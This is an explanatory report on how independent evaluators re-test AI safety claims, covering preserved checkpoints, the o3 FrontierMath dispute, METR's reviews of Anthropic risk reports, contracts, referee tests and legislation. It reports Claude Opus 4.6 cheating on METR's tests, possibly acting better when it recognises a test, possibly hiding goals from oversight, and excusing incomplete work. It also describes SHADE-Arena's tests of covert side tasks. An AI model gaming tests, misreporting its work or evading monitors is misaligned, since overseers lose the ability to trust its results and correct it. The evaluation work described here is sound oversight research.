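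Estimating these figures for a real safety test would take at least about five laboratories, all using the same checkpoint and each running the test several times on its own equipment. Takeshita and Suzuki describe a chemical safety study with five laboratories and three repetitions as typical of its field. With only five laboratories, the estimated standard deviation could easily be off by a factor of two. The limits would also apply only to models with similar failure rates, because a rate near 50% varies much more than one near 3%. Evaluators could do this now with an open-weight model, but they would need the developer's help for a closed one.

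Some AI researchers use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" differently from ISO. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures reproducibility across reworded prompts, and GPT-5 scored higher on it than on repeatability (0.962 against 0.932). This couldn't happen under ISO's definitions, because reproducibility there includes the variation between laboratories, which can only make agreement worse. An evaluator who reports a reproducibility figure should therefore list what changed between the runs and what stayed the same.

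### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it claimed that the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI reported that o3 scored about 10% in its own tests, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had previewed.

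| Possible cause | Could outsiders separate it from the others? |
|---|---|
| Chance | Yes |
| Problem set | Partly |
| Computing power | Partly |
| Harness | No |
| Model version | No |

Chance alone can't explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's result and Epoch's. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the older set and Epoch used the 290 in the newer one, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.

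The difference in problem sets probably can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the newer set contained all 180 of the older problems, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, o3 would have solved only 16% of the older set. Epoch could have calculated the actual figure from its stored results without running the model again.

Computing power is the best-supported explanation for the gap. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. If OpenAI's two scores differed only in computing power, it could account for the whole gap. But the match may be a coincidence, because Epoch had tested a different model in a different harness.

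Outsiders didn't have OpenAI's harness, so they couldn't isolate its effect. Epoch had also found a gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, and the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes its comment: "We lack full insight into their methods." Outsiders also couldn't isolate the effect of the model version, because that required the preview checkpoint. ARC Prize's tests of both versions make it plausible that the change of model mattered, but those tests used different tasks.

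OpenAI's access to the problems raised another doubt. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but comparing each version's score on the holdout set with its score on the rest would have been a useful check.

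Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so neither 25% nor 10% precisely measures o3's ability. But the errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap if both sides used many of the same faulty problems.

OpenAI could have separated the remaining causes by running both versions of o3 on the same problems, in both harnesses, with a small and a large computing budget. Epoch could have done only two of those eight runs, the ones that tested the released model in its own harness.

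## Publishing findings and handling the developer's reply

An evaluator whose result differs from the developer's should show the developer a draft before publishing. The developer may know about a crashed run or a wrong setting that explains the difference. But it also has an interest in softening the findings, so readers need to know what changed after it saw the draft, and why.

METR and Anthropic have left the best public record of how a reviewer can publish findings and handle a developer's reply. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three arguments by Anthropic that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR examined the reasoning and evidence but didn't replicate Anthropic's tests on a preserved checkpoint. The way the two organizations handled questions, drafts and corrections would still suit a dispute over a test score.

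### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't affect the main conclusion, and a critical one would probably affect it. METR raised no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
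| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Significant issues, before and after revision | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 |
| Minor issues, before and after revision | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 | 4, then 3 |
| Did METR accept the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on Anthropic's evidence |

Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) wrote the first report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety policy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft on 20 August. The team also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and an internal review of the draft, and had permission to ask Apollo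 Research about the early snapshot of Opus 4.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. A model punished for writing down bad intentions might learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

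METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched those answers. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but still thought that Opus 4 might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing, and might behave better when it recognised a test.

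METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the second exchange, in which Anthropic again shared an unredacted draft and an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. One of METR's two main objections was that the alignment tests proved less than Anthropic claimed, partly because Opus 4.6 might recognise them as tests. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two models. Its other main objection was that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

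Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped eight issues. One was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when other stages of training might produce them too. After the revision, METR fully agreed with the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals. It was still unsure whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding them from Anthropic's tests. METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

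Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 did on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had unnoticed faults. Because the review did not include re-testing, METR did not get the new score that running the corrected test on a preserved checkpoint would have produced.

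### The missing survey answer

The third exchange returned to the staff survey. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

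One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had been "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that one person gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

METR had repeated the mistake. In March it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, and it learned otherwise only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-up for the third review. An outsider who checks an argument without the underlying records can easily repeat the developer's errors, which is a good reason to ask for the records even when the summary looks clear.

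The other problems with the survey mattered more. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

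METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that mattered, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it had. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical. Because its grades depend partly on outside evidence, a reader who checks only for critical issues would miss that METR found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

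The same can happen with a test score. Suppose an evaluator finds that the developer gave its model far too little time on the hundred hacking exercises, but the model still solves only 19 with ten times as much. The developer's claim that the model stays below 20 still stands, although the original test couldn't have established it. The evaluator should publish separate verdicts on the test and the claim.

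### Why both reviews should stay public

In 2025, METR published only its review of the final report. A footnote gives the number of issues in an earlier version, but readers can't see what most of them were. In March 2026 and again in May, METR published two reviews, one of the report as Anthropic first wrote it and one that accounts for the revisions. METR (2026) advises readers to refer to the original.

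The May reviews show what readers can miss if they see only the revised version. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so the summary of its updated review lists no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. An appendix explains the correction, but someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had described the survey accurately from the start.

This matters most when a company has already acted on the original result. Suppose the developer in the hacking example releases its model because the model solved only 18 exercises, and re-scoring later raises the count to 21. The developer corrects its report and adds the stronger protections that its rule requires. Someone who reviewed only the new report would find the score accurate and the protections in place. They would need the original review to learn that the public had used the model without those protections,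 and that the developer's grading needed checking.

Removing an issue from a report also doesn't always mean that the model has improved. METR noticed that Opus 4.6, in its reasoning, often made excuses for incomplete solutions, for example by calling a problem "expected". METR first cited this as an objection to one of Anthropic's claims. It dropped the objection in the second March review but kept the behaviour in its list of clearly misaligned examples. A reader who has both versions can see that METR changed the report's wording without changing its observation of the model.

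A weakness of the arrangement is that METR wrote its updated reviews before Anthropic had published the revised reports. METR promised to update the reviews again if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinion. An evaluator could publish a hash of each version it reviews, so that readers can more easily check whether the public text is the same.

### Questions, drafts and replies

A re-evaluation of a test score could follow much the same steps:

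1. The evaluator sends written questions before it reaches a view. It asks which checkpoint produced the score, how many runs the developer discarded and whether anyone changed the grader. Like METR, it should ask the developer to let its own staff see the answers, since an employee may notice a mistake.
2. The evaluator sends a list of specific disagreements, followed by a full draft. In the third exchange, METR sent its list on 25 March and its draft on 14 April, so Anthropic could start checking facts before it saw how METR would present them.
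3. The developer replies with evidence, and the evaluator checks it against the retained samples. If the developer blames a broken practice server for five failures, the tool logs should show the errors.
4. The evaluator publishes its original findings, the developer's reply and any revised findings, with the reason for each change.

A re-evaluation can improve most on METR's reviews at the third step. In March, METR dropped one objection after Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 generally did discuss its cheating in its reasoning on a particular test. That may well be true, but an evaluator with the stored transcripts could count how often the model did this.

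METR marked that change well, though. It left the entry in place, labelled the issue as resolved by private correspondence, and explained what Anthropic had said. Readers can tell that METR changed its mind because of a statement they can't inspect.

### Statements on redactions

A developer may need to cut parts of its own report and may ask the evaluator to cut parts of the review, and readers need an account of both. For Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR compared the full text with the public version. It considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were correct, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements.

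Anthropic made five cuts in the report on Opus 4.6 and marked each one. It attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found the cuts reasonable but disputed some details. It thought that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm. The only change METR made to its own review was to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

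A redaction statement can also lead to more disclosure. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had cut about the differences between its models, because METR's conclusions partly depended on those differences. Anthropic then said in its public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power used to train Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers still don't have the estimate or the details, but they know what kind of evidence METR relied on.

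The statement for a disputed score can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in one sentence that any other cuts weren't important to the conclusions. An evaluator who can't honestly write such a sentence should describe what kind of information is missing and which finding it affects.

### Terms to agree before the test

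According to NPR, no common standard governs how evaluators work with AI companies or what they put in their reports, so evaluators and developers have to settle both in each contract. Under METR's terms for its March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication altogether. It let METR publish both times, and METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions. The terms for its Frontier Risk Report came closer to this, because the four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

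Apollo Research and the UK AISI don't seem to have published their terms in the same detail. Apollo released its comparison of the two versions of Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's permission, which suggests that Anthropic had some say over its release. The UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as informing governments, so some of its work may serve that purpose without being published.

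According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. DeepMind's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The reports would therefore reflect the testers' own view of how serious a result was only if DeepMind agreed with it.

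No standard contract exists for re-evaluating a preserved checkpoint, but these examples suggest what one should contain. The developer should have no right to block publication, though it may need a delay if the evaluator has found a working jailbreak, because publishing it would help attackers. In computer security, researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and a similar limit would work here. Until the deadline, the evaluator could report that the safeguard failed but keep the method secret. Publishing a correction to an inaccurate capability score doesn't help attackers in this way, so it needs no long delay.

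The contract should also set a deadline for the developer's reply. In March 2026, Anthropic took six days to revise a long report after receiving METR's draft. Ten business days should therefore be enough to check the facts about a single test, with an extension if the developer has to run the model again. If the deadline passes without a reply, the evaluator should be free to publish and note that the developer didn't respond.

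The two sides should list in advance what the developer may withhold. The list could reasonably include dangerous instructions, security measures and details of the model's design. The published report should always include the checkpoint's hash, the number of runs, the scores and the agreed margin for calling the results equal, because readers can't interpret the finding without them. If the questions are secret, the evaluator can publish a hash of the question set.

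Each correction should include a date and the reason for the change, and the old figure should stay visible beside the new one. The same applies to the evaluator's mistakes as to the developer's. If the evaluator reports 26 solved exercises and later finds that the model copied four solutions from the web, readers should be able to see the 26, the corrected 22 and the explanation.

The published findings should also describe the conditions of the test. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology abilities, disclosed under the standard that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It received four, after already reducing the scope of its work. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at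 least 20. A reader who knows this will rightly put less weight on a reassuring result. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels past evaluations by the company's role, such as "Partnership" for GPT-5 and "No company involvement" for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Confidentiality and unequal power

Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. METR agreed that the passages Anthropic cut in 2025 would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could also help someone avoid the monitoring. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between protecting a proprietary system and giving evaluators enough access to it. Evaluators also have secrets, including their test questions.

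The public can learn more when some correspondence is confidential. Anthropic told METR privately about the faults in its SHADE-Arena experiments, and METR then published that they existed. Anthropic might have been less willing to discuss an embarrassing problem if every message had been public. This is a reason for private discussion followed by a public account, but not for giving the developer a veto over the findings.

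Evaluators complain that they have little power to insist on better terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a 2026 paper, describes companies as largely controlling what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a veto may lose the work to one that accepts it.

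The law has so far done little to change this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. But the paper's account of the bill mentions no right for the auditor to re-test an old model or publish the result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but is not required to, and it had not done so, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

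### How companies respond to outside findings

Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that the developer will act on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of what happened after findings were published. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. From these, they picked out 211 adverse results about particular models or developers that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

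Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the outside finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

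The 86% probably overstates how often companies ignored a problem. A developer that fixed a jailbreak without crediting the person who reported it, or under a confidential agreement, would count as having given no response. Anthropic's changes after METR's reviews probably wouldn't count either, because rewriting a risk report doesn't change the model or its safeguards. Still, outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, and a company that had dealt with a problem would usually have little to lose by saying so.

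The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those used in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries. A re-evaluation contract could include a small version of these procedures. The developer would publish a dated reply to each finding, saying whether it accepts the finding and what it has changed. If it reports a fix, the evaluator should be able to run the same test on both the preserved checkpoint and the repaired model. If the developer rejects the finding and the two sides still disagree, a third body may have to decide.

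## Settling a dispute that remains

A developer and an outside evaluator may still disagree about a safety result after exchanging drafts, logs and replies. There appears to be no standing procedure for settling such a dispute, and no law or published evaluation contract seems to name a third body whose test both sides must accept. METR and Anthropic ended their exchanges by publishing separate conclusions, which was enough because METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time. If METR had thought a model too dangerous to release, readers would have had two opposing positions and little help in choosing between them.

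Brundage and colleagues want unresolved disagreements to go to a structured process such as arbitration, as long as it doesn't seriously delay the audit. They don't say who should arbitrate or whether the arbitrator should test the model. They also suggest that an oversight body could inspect auditors by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The repeat audit could serve as a referee test, in which a third body's result settles the dispute, if both sides agreed to this in advance.

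*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a review board to hear appeals against its audits. The board would rely mainly on the original audit meeting, so that appealing doesn't give the audited team extra time to prepare. The parties to a disputed test score could similarly limit the evidence to what exists on the day the dispute begins. Otherwise, the developer might keep looking for a harness that lowers the score and the evaluator for one that raises it.

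### Retained portions in other industries

Several industries prepare for disputes by setting part of a sample aside. The table outlines four such arrangements, from the World Anti-Doping Code and its laboratory standard, the US drug regulations 21 CFR 320.38 and 320.63, the UK's food sampling regulations, and ISO 4259, a standard for petroleum products.

| Field | Who holds the retained portion | What triggers the second test | Who runs it | Whose result stands |
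|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doping control | The accredited laboratory, in a sealed B bottle | A positive A sample, if the athlete or the authority wants B opened | Normally the same laboratory | A positive needs B to confirm A, unless the athlete waives the B test |
| US bioequivalence studies | Whoever ran the study, often a contract laboratory | A request from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | The FDA decides whether to rely on the study |
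| UK food law | The enforcement officer | A prosecution, actual or planned, in which the first analysis is disputed | The Government Chemist | The court decides, with the referee's certificate as evidence |
| Fuel sales | Supplier and buyer, with another sample for a third laboratory | Two laboratories that still disagree after repeating the test | A neutral laboratory that both accept | The average of all three, or of two if the third is too far off |

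In doping control, the athlete may attend the opening of the B bottle or send a representative. Under the rules, an accredited laboratory is presumed to have followed the standard. An athlete can challenge this by showing a departure from the standard that could reasonably have caused the positive result, and the authority must then prove that it didn't. Authorities can also re-analyse stored samples for up to ten years, using new methods to find drugs that the original laboratory could not detect.

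A bioequivalence study tests whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the brand-name version. The FDA introduced its rule on reserve samples after a scandal in the late 1980s, when some manufacturers had the brand-name drug tested in place of their own. The reserve must be large enough for the FDA to run all of the drug's release tests five times.

A UK food officer normally divides a sample into three parts. The officer sends one to the public analyst, gives one to the business, and keeps the last for the Government Chemist, who has acted as a referee since 1875. The officer can ask a defendant who wants the referee's analysis to pay towards it.

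Under ISO 4259, the two original laboratories set aside their first results and each produce at least three new ones. If their averages still differ by too much, they compare their equipment and procedures. They bring in a neutral laboratory only if this doesn't resolve the dispute.

### How far the comparison holds

A checkpoint has a large advantage over a food or fuel sample, or a doping laboratory's one small bottle of urine, because testing doesn't use it up. A copy is also identical to the original. A referee can therefore repeat a test a thousand times, and anyone who doubts the referee can later start again from the same file.

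Doping laboratories have validated ways to detect each substance, so a second analysis usually only has to establish whether the first was right. But methods for safety testing are much less settled, and testers often disagree about how to run a test. A referee who repeats the developer's hacking test exactly may confirm the score of 18 but not the conclusion that the model is too weak to mount a serious attack. The two sides must therefore tell the referee whether to check the score or the conclusion.

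Copying the doping rule would also protect the wrong party in some disputes. The B sample exists mainly to protect an athlete from a false positive. If an evaluator's discovery of a dangerous ability needed the same confirmation, bad luck could clear the model. For example, if the model can break into a certain server in 30% of attempts, a referee who tries five times has a 17% chance of seeing only failures. With twenty attempts, the chance falls below 0.1%. But even twenty failures wouldn't disprove a genuine break-in recorded in the evaluator's logs. The second run deserves more weight when the claim is about how often a model lies, because a single transcript proves little about frequency.

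The averaging in ISO 4259 makes sense because the laboratories apply one method to the same fuel, and earlier trials have established how much results from careful laboratories differ. Safety tests don't yet have such reproducibility limits. If a model solves 18 exercises in a basic harness and 26 in a better one, the average of 22 doesn't describe its performance in either.

Custody is the other weak point. In the four industries, the party whose product or conduct is in question usually doesn't have sole control of the retained sample. But the developer of a closed model normally has the only copies of the checkpoint, the filters and the logs, so it could delete them or give the referee a different checkpoint.

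The drug rule addresses the same danger of substitution and suggests a remedy. An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy of the checkpoint, with the key split so that neither the custodian nor the developer could open the file alone. A hash deposited before the original test would expose a swapped file, but only the deposited copy would protect against deletion. Under this proposal, developers would reasonably worry about theft from the custodian. For most models, it may be enough for the developer to keep the file under its own security and promise in the contract not to delete it during a dispute.

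### The European Commission's power to test models

The European Commission has the broadest legal power to order a test. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the power took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which followed on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules.

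The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as any access the provider's employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. Switching it off would help in a referee test because the developer couldn't see the questions and prepare the model for them.

The access rules don't mention superseded checkpoints. If the provider's staff can still load one, the Commission has a good argument that it can demand the same access. The provider could reply that the Commission is evaluating the current model and doesn't need the old one. The case for access would be strongest if the provider were still relying on the old test result to show that it complies with the Act. The power to demand access doesn't oblige anyone to keep weights, so it doesn't help if the checkpoint no longer exists.

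A similar question is whether the Commission's access covers helpful-only variants. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to state that it covers versions from before the provider adds safety measures. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The final access rules don't include that statement, although their reference to employee-level access may have the same effect. Uuk also criticised the draft for setting no minimum length for an evaluation, and the final rules don't set one either.

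An outside evaluator can't get a referee test on request under this power, because the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model. The AI Act gives a formal right to complain only to downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model. An evaluator can send its evidence to the Commission, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it. Uuk recommended a formal way for independent researchers to submit evidence during enforcement proceedings.

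The provider can object to an expert who isn't independent, but the Commission may dismiss the expert because of the objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the lack of independence. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, apart from its internal documents and some other protected material. The EU's Court of Justice can then review the fine. The provider probably can't appeal a test result that doesn't lead to a fine or an order, because EU courts generally review only acts with legal effects.

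### Licensed verifiers in the United States

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give private verifiers an official role. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the U.S. House in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, called independent verification organisations. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to assess its handling of catastrophic risks.

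Under the bill, the developer has 14 days after receiving the verifier's report to explain what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass this opinion to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer can argue with the verifier during these weeks, but the bill gives it no appeal against the verifier's finding.

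The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Of the laws and bills discussed here, this comes closest to providing for a referee test. But the bill doesn't require a different verifier for the second assessment, so the first verifier could check its own work. The provision also covers only verifiers' findings, which leaves out disputes between a developer and an unlicensed evaluator such as a university laboratory.

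A verifier could probably get access to a superseded checkpoint that still exists. The bill requires the developer to provide the systems, records and other information that are "reasonably necessary" for an assessment, and repeating an earlier test could make the old checkpoint necessary. The verifier must report any important limits the developer places on its access. The bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep weights. Developers and verifiers must keep the "materials supporting the report" for five years, and a lawyer might argue that this includes the tested checkpoint, but the phrase more naturally describes documents and data.

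The bill has a separate process for urgent dangers. If a verifier decides that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, even if the developer disagrees. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order to restrict or suspend the model, normally after hearing from the developer.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing to challenge that order, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the evidence behind the order and show that it is adequate. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. Twenty business days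 of testing would take about 28 of the 45 days, leaving a little over two weeks to prepare the checkpoint and harness.

These rights apply to the government's order, not the verifier's finding, and most disputes over test results would never lead to an order. If a developer gets 18 on its hacking test and an evaluator gets 26, the developer may need stronger protections, but the difference hardly proves that a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a danger becomes imminent.

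Under the licensing rules, the verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier in doubt would therefore have a reason to report the problem. This would partly offset the pressure not to report, which exists because the developer chooses and hires the verifier.

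State laws would add little. An auditor conducting annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 would need an old checkpoint mainly if the developer's safety framework had promised to preserve or retest it. Neither *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* nor the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill mentions a power in SB 315 to demand such a checkpoint or a way to appeal the auditor's finding.

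Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who may certify or audit AI. SB 813 originally proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have a defence in some lawsuits. Applying was voluntary, so a certifier could refuse a certificate to a company that withheld an old checkpoint but couldn't force the company to hand it over. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but registration wouldn't give an auditor access to a model. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, created a dedicated appeal for a developer or evaluator who disputes a test result.

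The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area. Trahan's office names SB 315 among the laws this provision targets. If the bill passes in its current form, the federal audit rule would probably replace Illinois's.

### A workable sequence

For now, the developer and the evaluator have to write their own procedure into the contract before the evaluator starts work. The sequence below combines parts of the arrangements above with the checks from earlier sections. No developer and evaluator are publicly known to have used all of it.

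1. *Agree on the claim.* The two sides write down the disputed claim, the checkpoint's hash, the largest difference they would consider unimportant and the result that would settle the question. They also name the referee at this point, before either knows whom the choice might favour.
2. *Exchange the transcripts.* Each side marks the other's transcripts with its own grader. They list every output on which the marks differ, with a reason.
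3. *Swap components.* They run the checkpoint with each other's harness, settings and grader, changing one at a time, until they know which change produces the gap.
4. *Run a joint test.* As in ISO 4259, both sides set aside their earlier scores and start again. Staff from both watch the same runs and receive the same logs. They raise objections to the setup before the first run, and may stop the test only for faults they listed in advance.
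5. *Go to the referee.* The referee gets one written question, the checkpoint, the retained samples and the logs of the joint test. It may ask both sides for explanations but doesn't let either change the question.
6. *Publish both positions.* The report includes the referee's result and each side's view of it. If a step couldn't be completed, the report gives the reason.

Most disputes should end before the fifth step. Suppose the developer's model solved 18 of the hundred hacking exercises, but an evaluator got 26 from the same checkpoint in a different harness. The developer's rule requires stronger protections at 20. The developer and the evaluator exchange transcripts and agree that two of the 26 successes were cheating, which lowers the evaluator's score to 24. They then swap components and find that the evaluator's harness accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap. In ten joint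 runs with that harness, the model solves an average of 22.5 exercises.

The developer then objects that the harness gives hints in four of the exercises. The evaluator replies that a real attacker could easily find the same information online. Both sides now accept the score and disagree only about whether the hints are fair. A referee could decide this by checking how the attacker was described in the original claim. If the claim was that the model couldn't mount an attack "unaided", the hints probably have to be removed.

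Suppose the referee removes them, runs the exercises ten more times and gets an average of 20.8. If the score typically varies by about 2.8 exercises from one run to the next, the 95% interval for the average of ten runs is about 1.7 either side, or 19.1 to 22.5. Because that interval extends below 20, the referee still can't be sure that the model's true average reaches 20.

The contract therefore needs a rule for unclear results. For dangerous capabilities, the safer rule is to treat the threshold as reached unless the whole interval falls below it. The developer would then have to add the protections. It could also pay for more runs; narrowing the interval to one exercise either side would take about 30. The two sides must set the maximum number of runs in advance, because a developer that can keep adding runs until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance.

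A referee's decision should be final between the two sides except on narrow grounds. The doping rules are a good model because they count a laboratory's mistake only if it could reasonably have caused the result. Either side could ask for a new test if the referee loaded the wrong checkpoint, had an undisclosed interest, or broke the protocol in a way that might have changed the outcome. A private agreement can't bind a regulator or a court, so the Commission could still order its own evaluation.

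### Choosing and paying the referee

A referee must have the skill to repeat the test, enough security to handle the model and no stake in the outcome. Few organisations meet all three conditions. METR and Apollo Research have the skill, but both depend on developers for access to models. The UK AISI doesn't need the developers' money and already tests their models. But its stated mission is to inform governments, so it might not want to settle private disputes.

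The Commission's rules for choosing experts could help. When appointing an expert, the Commission considers any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. Each expert must also declare their interests. Uuk wanted a broader test that included research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. A small nonprofit could easily depend on a developer for computing power without being paid by it, so a contract should cover these ties too.

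The simplest way to choose a referee is for the developer and evaluator to agree on one, plus two alternates, before the original evaluation. If they can't agree, each could cross names off a standing list, and an outside body could make the final choice. The Commission may keep such a list for its own evaluations, but no equivalent seems to exist for private disputes. Two organisations could also share the role, for example a university group that designs the test and a government institute that runs it on secure machines.

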